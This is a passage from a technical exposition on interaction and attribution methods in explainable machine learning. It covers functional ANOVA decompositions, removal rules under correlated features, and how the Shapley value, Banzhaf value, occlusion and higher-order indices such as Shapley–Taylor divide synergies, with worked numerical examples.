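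With independent features, the functional ANOVA terms are uncorrelated and their variances add up to the variance of the output. Under the same uniform distribution, each single feature accounts for 3/7 of the variance of x₁x₂ and the interaction accounts for 1/7. If absent features instead take their values from the baseline (0, 0), the interaction term is the whole function.

Averaging replaces the single reference point with a distribution, which still has to be chosen. *Bayesian Additive Regression Trees for functional ANOVA model* (2025) notes that the decomposition depends on the distributions used in the zero-average condition. If feature 1 usually takes values near 2, its deviation at the input (2, 3) is small, and so is the interaction.

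Lengerich and colleagues give an algorithm that computes functional ANOVA exactly for tree-based models, which store the joint effect of two features as a table of numbers. It subtracts each row's average from the entries in that row and adds it to the main effect of the row's feature, does the same for the columns, and repeats until every row and column averages zero. The model's predictions don't change. For two on-off features with all four combinations equally likely, the table for "and" starts with a 1 where both features are on and 0 elsewhere. The algorithm changes these entries to ¼ where the features are equal and −¼ where they differ. The table for "or" ends up with the same entries but opposite signs. On several real datasets, Lengerich and colleagues found that some effects read from a trained model before running the algorithm contradicted those read afterward.

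### What stays the same under every baseline

The pair's term for x₁x₂ is (x₁ − c)(x₂ − d), where c and d depend on the baseline, and no baseline makes it zero everywhere. *Interaction Pursuit with Feature Screening and Selection* (2016) gives the corresponding result for regressions with pairwise products. Shifting and rescaling the features changes the main-effect coefficients but only rescales the interaction coefficients, so a pair with no interaction still has none.

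Kuo and colleagues prove a much more general version, called *minimality*, which guarantees that the decomposition introduces no unnecessary interactions. If F can be written as a sum in which no term uses all the features of a group Z, then f_S = 0 for every group S that contains Z, whichever projections Pⱼ one chooses.

If S contains Z, the formula for f_S includes a factor I − Pⱼ for every feature j in Z. Each term of the given sum lacks at least one of these features. Removing that feature leaves the term unchanged, so the feature's factor maps the term to zero. The operations are linear and can be applied in any order, so the whole sum becomes zero.

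The largest interacting groups therefore do not depend on the baseline. A group is largest if its term is a non-zero function and no bigger group containing it has a non-zero term. Suppose S is largest for one baseline. For a second baseline, some group containing S must have a non-zero term, since otherwise minimality would make the term of S zero for the first baseline. If that group were bigger than S, the same argument with the baselines swapped would give a bigger group containing S a non-zero term for the first baseline, contradicting the assumption that S is largest there. So S is also largest for the second baseline. The same argument works for averaging. Gevaert and Saeys call the collection of largest groups the *minimal dependency structure* of the function, and prove that every function has exactly one.

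In the running example, the only largest group is {1, 2, 3}. Its term from a baseline (c₁, c₂, c₃) is 2(x₁ − c₁)(x₂ − c₂)(x₃² − c₃²). The table shows zero for the baseline (1, 1, 1) because the term from that baseline is zero when x₃ = 1. This is consistent with the result, which concerns the whole function rather than its value at one point. The result does not cover smaller groups. For example, the term of {2, 3} is zero everywhere from the baseline (0, 0, 0), but it is 2(x₂ − 1)(x₃² − 1) from (1, 1, 1).

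Minimality is useful in practice because a test for interactions can use any convenient baseline. Goda (2018), in *On the separability of multivariate functions*, gives one for whether F is the sum of a function of the features in S and a function of all the others. This is the case exactly when

F(x) − F(x_S) − F(x_{N∖S}) + F(x') = 0 for every input x,

where N∖S is the group of all features outside S. For S = {1} in the running example, with baseline zero and input (2, 3, 1), the left side is 30 − 6 − 0 + 0 = 24, so feature 1 does not act separately from the other two. One non-zero result settles the question, but one zero does not. With the baseline (1, 1, 1) and S = {3}, the same input gives 30 − 6 − 30 + 6 = 0, although feature 3 does interact. Goda therefore draws many inputs and baselines at random and estimates how much of the output's variance comes from interactions between the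 two sets of features.

Derivatives provide another test. Ba and colleagues prove that if the mixed derivative of F with respect to two features is zero everywhere, every term that contains both features is zero. If we draw the features as points and connect two points whenever their mixed derivative is not zero everywhere, a group can have a synergy only if every pair in it is connected. This condition is not sufficient, as x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃ shows, because all three pairs are connected but the three features have no joint synergy.

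### Removing features when the data are correlated

Real features are rarely independent, so mixing values from two sources can produce impossible inputs. Mase and colleagues give the examples of a patient whose systolic blood pressure is lower than the diastolic and a person who graduated before being born. Training data contains few such cases, if any, so a model's outputs for them may be arbitrary.

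Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, distinguish three ways to remove the features outside S. All three keep the features in S at their input values and differ in what they do with the rest:

- **Baseline** removal sets them to fixed values b.
- **Marginal** removal averages the output over values drawn from the data, regardless of the values of the features in S.
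- **Conditional** removal averages the output only over cases in which the features in S have their input values. It estimates what one would expect the model to output if one knew only those features.

In each case, the term of S is the alternating sum over subgroups of S. If the features are independent, marginal and conditional removal are the same and give functional ANOVA. If the model is also linear in each feature separately, as x₁x₂ is, they give the same terms as a baseline at the mean.

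Fumagalli and colleagues compare the three using two features with a joint normal distribution, with means μ₁ and μ₂, variances σ₁² and σ₂², and covariance σ₁₂. Their first model is linear, F = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂. Baseline removal gives each feature the term βᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ), marginal removal gives βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), and neither produces an interaction.

Under conditional removal, knowing x₁ also changes what one expects of feature 2. Its expected value is μ₂ + (σ₁₂/σ₁²)(x₁ − μ₁), so the term of feature 1 is

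f₁ = (β₁ + β₂σ₁₂/σ₁²)(x₁ − μ₁).

Feature 1 gets its own effect plus the part of feature 2's effect that it predicts, and likewise for feature 2. Their two terms then count some of the effect twice, and the pair's term has to correct for this:

f₁₂ = −(β₂σ₁₂/σ₁²)(x₁ − μ₁) − (β₁σ₁₂/σ₂²)(x₂ − μ₂).

So a purely linear model has an "interaction" whenever its inputs are correlated, unless the two correction terms cancel. This interaction measures overlapping information in the data and does not come from the model.

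The table gives numbers for a sum and a product at the input (2, 3). Both features have mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation is 0.5, and the baseline is (0, 0).

| Removal | x₁ + x₂: {1} | {2} | {1, 2} | x₁x₂: {1} | {2} | {1, 2} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Marginal | 2 | 3 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 6.5 |
| Conditional | 3 | 4.5 | −2.5 | 1.5 | 4 | 0 |

For the product, the last two rows add up to 5.5 because the average output is 0.5. At this input, conditional removal gives an interaction for the sum and none for the product.

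Conditional removal does not fit the construction of Kuo and colleagues, because the result depends on the order in which features are removed. Take the model F = x₁ with the same distribution. Removing feature 1 leaves x₂/2, and then removing feature 2 leaves x₁/4. In the opposite order, removing feature 2 changes nothing, and then removing feature 1 leaves x₂/2.

Minimality fails too. In an extreme example from Gevaert and Saeys, the model is again F = x₁, but feature 2 always equals feature 1 in the data. The conditional terms are x₁ for feature 1, x₂ for feature 2 and −x₁ for the pair. Feature 2 therefore has both an effect of its own and an interaction even though the model does not use it, which violates the null feature axiom. Some researchers want unused features to be able to receive non-zero scores. Mase and colleagues give the example of an auditor who suspects a model of discriminating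 by a protected attribute that is not one of its inputs. Only a conditional method can give that attribute a non-zero score.

Marginal removal is a milder departure. It draws the removed features jointly, so removing both features from x₁x₂ leaves their average product, 0.5, while removing them one after the other leaves 0. This difference produces the −0.5 in the table. Gevaert and Saeys show that a linear removal operation satisfies minimality exactly when removing a feature that a function does not depend on never changes the result, whichever other features have already been removed. Marginal removal meets this condition, so it still satisfies minimality.

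Giles Hooker's generalised functional ANOVA (2007) uses the joint distribution of the data without finding interactions in linear models. It requires the term for each group of features to be uncorrelated with every function of a smaller subgroup. For x₁ + x₂, the terms x₁ and x₂ already meet this requirement, so the interaction is zero whenever the features are not perfectly correlated. For x₁x₂ in the example above, the terms at (2, 3) are 1.2 for x₁, 3.2 for x₂ and 1.1 for their interaction.

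These terms are harder to compute because no simple average produces them, but recent work has made progress. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026) constructs an explicit set of basis functions for continuous features on a bounded box, if their joint density is bounded above and away from zero. The terms can then be computed by estimating coefficients. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (2026) treats categorical features and notes that, at a given input, the terms act as the model's Harsanyi dividends.

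Gevaert and Saeys prove that a function cannot be split into joint effects without deciding what absence means. They show that every method that writes functions as sums of terms f_S, each depending only on the features in S, comes from some removal rule. For a function F, the rule defines "F with only the features in S present" as the sum of the terms f_T for all groups T inside S. With all features present this is F, and the alternating sum recovers the original terms. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the rule is sensible. Even the useless method that assigns every function entirely to the group of all features has a removal rule, under which removing any feature leaves zero.

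### The scale of the output and the choice of features

A model's output can be expressed on different scales, and a change of scale can create or remove an interaction. If x₁ and x₂ are positive, then

log(x₁x₂) = log x₁ + log x₂.

From the baseline (1, 1) to the input (2, 3), the product of the two features has a synergy of 1 for feature 1, 2 for feature 2 and 2 for the pair. The logarithm of the product has synergies of log 2, log 3 and 0, in the same order.

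The same happens when one fits a model to data. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) simulates 1,000 observations in which the logarithm of the outcome is x₁ + x₂ plus noise. A regression of the logarithm estimates the interaction coefficient at −0.018, not significantly different from zero, but a regression of the outcome itself finds a significant interaction.

This matters for any classifier that adds up evidence as log-odds and then converts the sum into a probability, because the conversion is not linear. *Evaluating individualized treatment effect predictions* (2022) explains that a medical treatment that changes every patient's log-odds by the same amount therefore changes their risks by different amounts. Suppose the log-odds are −4 at the baseline and each of two features adds 2, so the features do not interact in the log-odds. The probability rises from 0.018 to 0.119 with either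 feature and to 0.5 with both. Each feature contributes 0.101 alone, and the pair has a synergy of 0.280, more than half of the total change. If the log-odds start at 0 instead, the pair's synergy is −0.280.

Not every interaction can be removed in this way. *Interpretation of interaction* (2007) calls an interaction *removable* if some transformation of the outcome makes the effects additive. An interaction is not removable if an effect changes direction, for example if a treatment helps men on average and harms women. An increasing transformation preserves the direction of each effect, but additive effects would have to point the same way for both sexes. Exclusive-or is not removable either, because switching on one feature raises the output when the other is off and lowers it when the other is on. The same is true of the product x₁x₂ if x₁ can be both positive and negative. *Interpretation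 of interaction* also warns against removing an interaction by moving to a scale that nobody can interpret.

The choice of input features matters as well. Re-expressing each feature separately is harmless: if one converts a temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit, and its baseline value with it, the model's outputs at the mixed points are the same as before, and so are the synergies. Combining features is different. With u = x₁ + x₂ and v = x₁ − x₂,

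x₁x₂ = (u² − v²)/4,

which has no interaction between u and v. At the input (2, 3) with baseline zero, u contributes 6.25 and v contributes −0.25. If x₁ and x₂ are the incomes of a couple, the model has an interaction when it is described in terms of the two incomes, and none when it is described in terms of their total and their difference.

Apart from a constant factor, this change of features is a rotation by 45 degrees. A rotation can create interactions as easily as remove them. Goda mentions that designers of optimisation benchmarks rotate easy, separable functions to make them harder. Ba and colleagues instead search for the rotation that leaves the fewest interactions, using the function's first and second derivatives at a sample of points. Even the largest interacting groups, which are the same for every baseline, can disappear under such a rotation. But the new features are weighted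 sums of the old ones and may mean little to the person who needs the explanation.

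## How the Shapley value and occlusion divide a synergy among single features

The model, the baseline and the choice of features determine the synergies. In the running example, with baseline zero and input (2, 3, 1), feature 1 has a synergy of 6, the pair {1, 2} has 12, and all three features together have 12. An attribution method scores only single features, so it needs a rule for dividing each synergy of 12 among the features involved.

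### The Shapley value

If we switch the features on one at a time and credit each with the change it causes, the scores depend on the order, as the first section showed. The *Shapley value* is the average over all orders. The running example has six:

| Order | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 6 | 12 | 12 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 6 | 24 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 18 | 0 | 12 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
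| 3, 1, 2 | 6 | 24 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 16 | 10 | 4 |

The credit for feature i depends on which features come before it, but not on how they are arranged. We can therefore replace the average over orders with a sum over groups T that do not contain i:

Shapᵢ(x, x', F) = Σ [|T|! (n − 1 − |T|)! / n!] · [F(x_{T∪{i}}) − F(x_T)].

The first factor is the fraction of orders in which exactly the features of T come before i.

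To see how this divides a synergy, take a model that is a pure interaction Φ of a group S with s features. Its output is zero as long as any feature of S is at its baseline. In every order, the output therefore jumps from zero to Φ(x) when we switch on the last member of S, and that member gets all the credit. Each member comes last equally often, so each gets Φ(x)/s on average. Every model is a constant plus a sum of pure interactions, and the Shapley value is linear, so

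Shapᵢ(x, x', F) = Σ φ_S(F)(x) / |S|, where the sum runs over all groups S that contain i.

For feature 1 this gives 6 + 12/2 + 12/3 = 16. Feature 2 gets 12/2 + 12/3 = 10 and feature 3 gets 12/3 = 4, matching the table. Harsanyi found the rule for games in 1963, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn state it for continuous inputs. They also state that the Shapley value is the only linear attribution method that divides each synergy equally among its features. Equal division determines the scores for every pure interaction, and linearity then determines them for every model, because every model is a sum of pure interactions.

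The four axioms of the first section still allow unequal shares of x₁²x₂. Equal shares follow if we also require the scores to depend only on the outputs at the mixed points. Then x₁²x₂ becomes a game whose value is 12 when features 1 and 2 are both present and 0 otherwise. Nothing in this game shows which feature was squared, so the two features are interchangeable and symmetry gives them 6 each. Gevaert and Saeys use this argument, one unanimity game at a time, to prove that the Shapley value is unique for games. Anyone who thinks the squared feature should get more than half needs a method that uses other information about the model, such as Integrated Gradients, which uses derivatives.

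### Occlusion, the Banzhaf value and single additions

Several other methods also score a feature by how much the output changes when we switch it on, but they differ in which other features are already on. If the features of T are on and we add feature i, the output changes by the sum of the synergies of all groups made up of i and any members of T. The synergy of a group S that contains i therefore counts in full if the rest of S is already on, and not at all otherwise. Feature i's share of that synergy is the fraction of cases in which the rest of S is already on.

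The simplest method adds one feature to the baseline. No other feature is on, so the score includes only the feature's own synergy.

*Occlusion* starts from the full input, sets one feature to its baseline and records how far the output falls. Every other feature keeps its input value, so each feature in a group gets the group's whole synergy, and a synergy of three features is counted three times across the scores.

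The *Banzhaf value*, which comes from the study of voting power, averages a feature's contribution over all groups of other features, weighting each group equally. Each other feature belongs to half of these groups, so the remaining s − 1 members of S are all present in 1/2^(s−1) of them.

| Method | Each member's share of a synergy of s features | Sum of the shares | Scores in the example | Total |
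|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature added to the baseline | 1 if s = 1, otherwise 0 | 1 if s = 1, otherwise 0 | 6, 0, 0 | 6 |
| Banzhaf value | 1/2^(s−1) | s/2^(s−1) | 15, 9, 3 | 27 |
| Shapley value | 1/s | 1 | 16, 10, 4 | 30 |
| Occlusion | 1 | s | 30, 24, 12 | 66 |

Only the Shapley value's shares add up to the output change of 30. The Banzhaf value distributes all of a two-feature synergy, but only three quarters of a three-feature synergy and about 2% of a ten-feature synergy.

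All four methods can be derived from one probability, t. Suppose each of the other features is on with probability t, independently of the rest. The other members of S are then all on with probability t^(s−1), which is the feature's share of the synergy for that t. Setting t to 0 gives the method that adds one feature to the baseline, ½ gives the Banzhaf value, and 1 gives occlusion. Averaging t^(s−1) over t from 0 to 1 gives 1/s, the Shapley share.

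Fumagalli and colleagues use the same ordering to classify explanation methods. They call the effect of a feature on its own the *pure effect*, the Shapley value the *partial effect*, and the effect measured by occlusion the *full effect*. The partial effect lies between the other two. Feature 3 in the example has a pure effect of 0, a partial effect of 4 and a full effect of 12. They computed all three for a language model that rates the sentiment of film reviews, using the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". The word "but" had a negative pure effect and positive partial and full effects. It lowers the rating by itself but raises it in combination with other words, and its interactions with both "bad" and "enjoyable" were strongly positive.

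If a feature's pure and full effects differ, the feature interacts with others. Computing each effect takes only two evaluations of the model. Equal effects are weaker evidence that the feature does not interact, because its positive and negative synergies can cancel.

An exact Shapley value generally requires the outputs at all 2ⁿ mixed points. Behnam (2026), in *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined*, shows that the data may not determine the value when one cannot choose which points to observe. In this case, an AI agent retrieves some of its stored memories for each task and logs whether it succeeded. If it always retrieves exactly k memories, the log does not determine the Shapley value of any memory, however many tasks it covers. Even if the memories do not interact, one could raise the value of each by some amount, lower the expected success without any memories by k times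 that amount, and predict the same results.

### Redundant features and merged features

Occlusion scores are easy to misread when features duplicate each other. For max(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the synergies are 1 for x₁ alone, 1 for x₂ alone and −1 for the pair. Occlusion assigns the whole −1 to each feature, so both score zero, although together they raised the output from 0 to 1. The Shapley value assigns half of the −1 to each feature, so each scores ½.

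Chang, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Rethinking Shapley Value for Negative Interactions in Non-Convex Games*, argue that the Shapley value can also undervalue redundant features. Their example has eight on-off features:

max(x₁, x₂, x₃, 4x₄) + max(6x₅, 6x₆, 6x₇, 7x₈).

Alone, feature 8 raises the output by 7 and feature 4 by 4, yet feature 8 has the smaller Shapley value, 2.5 compared with 3.25. Feature 8 adds 7 if it comes before features 5, 6 and 7, but only 1 if any of them is already on, while feature 4 adds either 4 or 3, depending on the order.

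Chang and colleagues write the Shapley value as a feature's own effect plus a weighted sum of its interactions with each other feature, measured with different sets of features present. They then drop the negative interactions. In the example, this raises feature 8's score to 7 and feature 4's to 4. No interaction there is positive, so each new score is the feature's own effect. The new scores add up to 32, while the output changes by only 11, so they no longer divide the change. The method may still suit someone who wants to know which features could have produced the output.

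They also tried the new scores on a film review that a language model had classified as negative. Sampled Shapley values highlighted only "hardly be", whereas the new scores highlighted "can hardly be taken seriously on any level". The longer phrase is easier to understand, but this doesn't show that it is closer to how the model works.

Scores also depend on how finely we divide the input into features. If we treat features 1 and 2 of the running example as a single feature, the last 12 becomes a synergy of two features instead of three. Feature 3's Shapley value then rises from 4 to 6, and the merged feature gets 24, less than the sum of the old scores, 16 + 10 = 26. Feature 3's Banzhaf value also rises, from 3 to 6, but the merged feature gets the sum of the old scores, 15 + 9 = 24. According to Gevaert and Saeys, the Banzhaf value is the only *semivalue* with this property. A semivalue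 is a weighted average of a feature's contributions in which the weights depend only on how many other features are on. All four methods in the table above are semivalues.

### Fourteen methods as weighted sums

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Fourteen Post-Hoc Attribution Methods With Taylor Interactions*, extend this kind of comparison to methods with very different origins. They expand the model around the baseline as a Taylor series, which writes a smooth function as a sum of products of powers, such as x₁²x₂. The terms that contain only feature j add up to its separate effect, ψ(j). Those that contain exactly the features of a larger group S add up to the group's joint effect, J(S), which they prove equal to its Harsanyi dividend. The separate and joint effects are therefore the synergies. Each method's score for feature i then has the form

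aᵢ = Σ w_{i,j} ψ(j) + Σ w_{i,S} J(S),

where the first sum runs over single features and the second over larger groups. The methods differ in their weights w, some of which also depend on the powers in each Taylor term.

An earlier version, *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023), derives the weights and judges them by three principles:

- **Low approximation error.** The scores should cover nearly all of the effects.
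- **No unrelated allocation.** An effect should go only to the features involved in it.
- **Complete allocation.** The shares of each effect should add up to that effect.

The last two are the null feature and completeness axioms, applied to one effect at a time.

Six of the methods work backward through a neural network, dividing each unit's score among the units that feed into it. They are two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), Deep Taylor, two versions of DeepLIFT, and DeepShap. The other eight include Grad-CAM, which scores regions of an image using a network's internal features. Two more of the eight, Prediction Difference (based on occlusion) and Expected Gradients (based on Integrated Gradients), average over several baselines.

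| Methods | How they divide a joint effect | Principle broken |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient×Input, Grad-CAM, LRP-ε | not at all, since they use only one first-order term per feature | low approximation error |
| Occlusion of single features, Prediction Difference | the whole effect to every member | complete allocation |
| Occlusion of image patches | the whole effect to every pixel in any patch that contains a member | no unrelated allocation, complete allocation |
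| LRP-αβ, Deep Taylor | partly to features outside the group | no unrelated allocation |
| Shapley value, DeepShap | equally among the members | none |
| Integrated Gradients, Expected Gradients, DeepLIFT Rescale | among the members, according to their powers | none |
| DeepLIFT RevealCancel | among the members, with separate treatment of those that raise and those that lower a unit's input | none |

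Eight of the fourteen methods break at least one principle. (The authors' group, SJTU XAI Lab, counts seven in a summary.) LRP-αβ, for example, separates a unit's inputs into those with positive and those with negative contributions. It can then give a feature on the positive side part of a joint effect that involves only features on the negative side.

For the methods that work backward through the network, the theorems apply to a single layer. A rule that divides effects correctly in each layer may not divide the synergies of the whole network correctly. DeepLIFT satisfies all three principles, but Sundararajan and colleagues showed that it can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function.

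Gradient×Input multiplies each feature by the model's slope at the input, whereas joint effects are measured from the baseline. For x₁x₂ at the input (2, 3), with baseline zero, it gives each feature 6, the whole synergy. In this example, the method therefore responds to the joint effect but counts it twice, as occlusion does.

Deng and colleagues checked their formulas for seven of the methods on models trained to recognise handwritten digits, keeping only the first- and second-order terms of the Taylor series. The formulas differed from the actual scores by at most 0.16% for a quadratic model and 2.69% for a small neural network. But the baselines were slightly perturbed copies of the inputs, and over such short distances the higher-order terms are likely to be small. The test therefore provides little evidence of how accurate the formulas are for baselines far from the input, such as a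 black image.

The three principles do not determine how to divide a joint effect among the members of a group. Equal shares and shares based on powers both satisfy them, and Deng and colleagues think the better choice depends on the task.

### Different synergies, same scores

Dividing the synergies among single features loses information. With baseline zero and input (1, 1, 1), the functions

3x₁x₂x₃ and x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃

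both have Shapley values of 1, 1 and 1. The first has a single synergy of 3 for all three features, and the second has a synergy of 1 for each pair. From the Shapley values alone, nobody can tell which of the two functions produced them.

Occlusion does distinguish the two functions, because it gives each feature 3 in the first and 2 in the second. With three features, all seven synergies can be calculated from the pure, partial and full effects. This does not mean that combining enough attribution methods will always recover the interactions.

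With four features this fails. Take the input (1, 1, 1, 1), baseline zero and the functions

F = x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ and G = x₁x₃ + x₂x₄.

In both functions, every feature belongs to exactly one pair with a synergy of 1, so each feature gets ½ from the Shapley and Banzhaf values, 1 from occlusion and 0 from adding single features to the baseline. These scores are the same for F and G, even though setting features 3 and 4 to their baseline lowers the output of F from 2 to 1 and that of G from 2 to 0.

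F − G is a known example of a game in which every semivalue gives every feature a score of zero. Its synergies are 1 for {1, 2} and {3, 4} and −1 for {1, 3} and {2, 4}, so each feature's synergies cancel. *What Semivalues Cannot See* (Fried, 2026) proves that all semivalues together determine only each feature's total synergy at each group size. For instance, they determine feature 1's total synergy in pairs, but not how that total is divided among its partners. For n features, these totals amount to n² − n + 1 independent numbers, compared with 2ⁿ − 1 synergies. That is 7 out of 7 for three features, 13 out of 15 for four and 91 out of 1,023 for ten.

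How much this matters depends on the model. Fried measured, from 0 to 1, how much of a game the semivalues can detect. Classical applications of the Shapley value, such as dividing the costs of an airport, scored between 0.90 and 1.00, while a random game scored 0.089. He suggests that the Shapley value gained its reputation on problems with unusually little hidden structure. When it matters which features work together, as it does for F and G, we need scores for pairs or larger groups.

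## How k-th order indices divide synergies that are too large to report

A model with n features has 2ⁿ − 1 groups to score, so most interaction methods stop at pairs or triples. A method that stops at pairs (k = 2) must divide the three-feature synergy of 12 in the running example among the three pairs and three single features.

### Why the answer is no longer unique

The uniqueness theorem for k = n uses a baseline test that gives a group S a score of zero if F(x_S) never changes. For smaller k, this test contradicts completeness. The term 2x₁x₂x₃² is zero whenever one of its features is at baseline, so the test would give every individual feature and every pair a score of zero. A second-order method scores only these groups, but completeness requires its scores for this term to add up to 12.

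Lundstrom and Razaviyayn therefore apply the test only to synergies that are small enough to report. Their *baseline test for interactions* with k ≤ n is:

if Φ_S is a pure interaction of a group S with |S| ≤ k, then Iᵏ_T(x, x', Φ_S) = 0 for every proper subgroup T of S.

The printed condition is T ⊆ S, but this would include S itself and leave no group to receive the synergy. Together with null feature and completeness, the test gives the whole synergy to S. If a linear method passes the test, a group's score is its own synergy plus some share of the synergy of each group of more than k features that contains it.

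The axioms say little about those shares. Suppose a method uses only the outputs at the mixed points, so that symmetry makes all members of a synergy interchangeable. At order 2, a synergy of size 1 among s features then gives some share a to each feature and some share b to each pair. Completeness requires

s·a + [s(s − 1)/2]·b = 1.

For each s above 2, this is one equation with two unknowns. With three features, one can choose a = 1/3 and b = 0, or a = 0 and b = 1/3, or a = −1/6 and b = 1/2. Methods that use derivatives have more freedom, because they can treat the members of a group differently.

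In every solution, splitting each pair's score equally between its two members gives each feature a + (s − 1)b/2, which the equation makes equal to 1/s, the feature's Shapley share. Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, call such a decomposition of a feature's attribution "hierarchically efficient". Complete and symmetric second-order indices thus give each feature the same Shapley value after this split, but differ in how much of it they report for the feature alone and how much for its pairs.

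Dhamdhere and colleagues remove the remaining freedom with a stronger axiom, *interaction distribution*:

if Φ_S is a pure interaction of any group S, then Iᵏ_T(x, x', Φ_S) = 0 for every proper subgroup T of S with fewer than k features.

If S has at most k features, all its proper subgroups have fewer than k features, so the axiom includes the baseline test. If S is larger, its synergy can go only to groups of exactly k features. A method that divides large synergies in this way is *top-distributing*. At order 2 this means a = 0, so the equation gives b = 2/(s(s − 1)).

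### The Shapley interaction index and n-Shapley values

Guillermo Owen proposed the oldest of the indices for pairs in 1972, and Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens extended it to larger groups in 1999. It starts from the interaction of a group S in the presence of other features T,

δ_S(T) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|W|) F(x_{W∪T}), where the sum runs over all subsets W of S.

As before, this equals the sum of the synergies of all groups made up of S and any members of T. The *Shapley interaction index* is a weighted average over T:

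Δ_S = Σ [|T|! (n − |T| − |S|)! / (n − |S| + 1)!] · δ_S(T), where the sum runs over all groups T that share no feature with S.

The weights come from merging the features of S into a single player and putting all players in random order. T is the set of features that come before the merged player. The synergy of a larger group R that contains S counts only if all the other members of R are in T. If there are m other members, this happens with probability 1/(m + 1), so a pair gets half of a three-feature synergy and a third of a four-feature synergy.

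The *recursive axiom* singles out this index. For a pair, it requires the score of {i, j} to equal the Shapley value of i when j is always present minus the Shapley value of i when j is always absent. Larger groups follow the same pattern. Tsai and colleagues point out that every score is therefore determined by the scores of single features, so the uniqueness of the Shapley value carries over to all groups. They consider this axiom less natural than the others because it serves mainly to guarantee uniqueness.

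The index violates completeness. In the running example, the single features get their Shapley values, which add up to 30, and the pairs add another 18, 6 and 6. Rescaling would not fix this, because the excess depends on the model. For a product of n on-off features, Dhamdhere and colleagues calculate that the pair scores alone add up to n/2, while the output changes by 1. For majority functions, the sum over all groups alternates in sign and grows in magnitude without limit as features are added.

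The obvious correction is to subtract half of each pair's score from each of its members. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, extend this correction to any order and call the results *n-Shapley values*. The n in the name is the order, written k here:

Iᵏ_S = Σ B_|K| · Δ_{S∪K}, where the sum runs over all groups K that share no feature with S and satisfy |S| + |K| ≤ k.

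The coefficients are the Bernoulli numbers, B₀ = 1, B₁ = −1/2, B₂ = 1/6, B₃ = 0 and so on. Completeness requires these values. Going from order 1 to order 2 adds Δ for each pair, so each of the pair's two features must lose Δ/2. Going to order 3 adds Δ for each triple. Each of the triple's three pairs loses Δ/2, which removes Δ/2 more in total than was added, so each of its three features gains Δ/6.

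For a group T and a synergy that involves m further features, the share is

The formula is Σ C(m, j) · B_j / (m − j + 1), where j runs from 0 to the smaller of k − |T| and m.

(The published theorem has a different binomial coefficient, which would give each feature 1/12 of a four-feature synergy at order 2 and break completeness.) If the synergy is small enough to report, j runs to m, and the sum is zero for every m above 0 by the definition of the Bernoulli numbers, so n-Shapley values pass the baseline test.

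At order 2, each pair gets 1/(s − 1) of a synergy of s features, and each single feature gets 1/s − 1/2 of it, which is negative when s exceeds 2. In the running example, the pairs keep their scores of 18, 6 and 6, while features 1, 2 and 3 get 4, −2 and −2.

Dhamdhere and colleagues considered the correction for pairs and objected to these negative scores. Their example is x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + c·x₁x₂x₃ with on-off features. They expect a score of 1 for each feature and c/3 for each pair. The corrected index gives each pair c/2 and each feature 1 − c/6 (they print 1 − c/3). If c is large, a feature that adds 1 by itself gets a negative score.

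### The Shapley–Taylor index

The Shapley–Taylor index does give the expected scores. Its formula has two cases:

- If |S| < k, the score is the group's synergy, φ_S.
- If |S| = k, the score is (k/n) · Σ δ_S(T) / C(n − 1, |T|), where the sum runs over all groups T that share no feature with S.

The weights in the second case also come from random orders, but of all n features, with none merged. T is the set of features that come before every member of S. In each order, a synergy of more than k features goes entirely to the last k of its members. For k = 1 this is the Shapley value, where the whole synergy goes to the last member. Every subgroup of k members comes last equally often, so averaged over all orders, each gets 1/C(s, k) of a synergy of s features.

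The proof of uniqueness treats each synergy separately. The null feature axiom restricts the scores to subgroups of the synergy's features, and interaction distribution rules out subgroups with fewer than k features. Symmetry makes the remaining scores equal, and completeness then determines their value. As with the Shapley value, this argument works only for methods that use nothing but the mixed points. A gradient-based method such as Sum of Powers can be top-distributing and still divide a synergy unequally among the groups.

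The running example gets 6, 0 and 0 for its features, 16 for the pair {1, 2}, and 4 for each of the other pairs.

### Recursive Shapley and two ways to repair it

Recursive Shapley applies the Shapley value to its own output. At order 2, the score of feature i is i's share of its own attribution, and the score of the pair i and j is i's share of j's attribution plus j's share of i's. Baniecki and colleagues prove that this is the same decomposition of the Shapley value that Kjell Hausken and Matthias Mohr gave in 2001.

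Each step divides a synergy of s features by s. At order 2, each feature gets 1/s² of the synergy and each pair gets 2/s². At order k, a group T gets N/s^k, where N is the number of sequences of length k that contain every member of T and no other feature. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that Recursive Shapley is the only linear index with this rule. This uniqueness does not justify the rule, since any rule for dividing synergies determines exactly one linear index.

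The same fractions apply to synergies small enough to report, so the index fails the baseline test here as it did at full order. In the running example, the index assigns about 10.33, 4.33 and 1.33 to the features and 8.67, 2.67 and 2.67 to the pairs.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn repair this by assigning the reportable synergies first and using the recursion only for what remains:

RS*_T(F) = φ_T(F) + RS_T(F − Σ φ_S(F)), where the sum runs over all groups S of at most k features, including the empty one.

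This is *augmented Recursive Shapley*. It passes the baseline test, but it isn't top-distributing, because single features still get a small share of every large synergy. In the running example, the features now score 7.33, 1.33 and 1.33, and the pairs score 14.67, 2.67 and 2.67.

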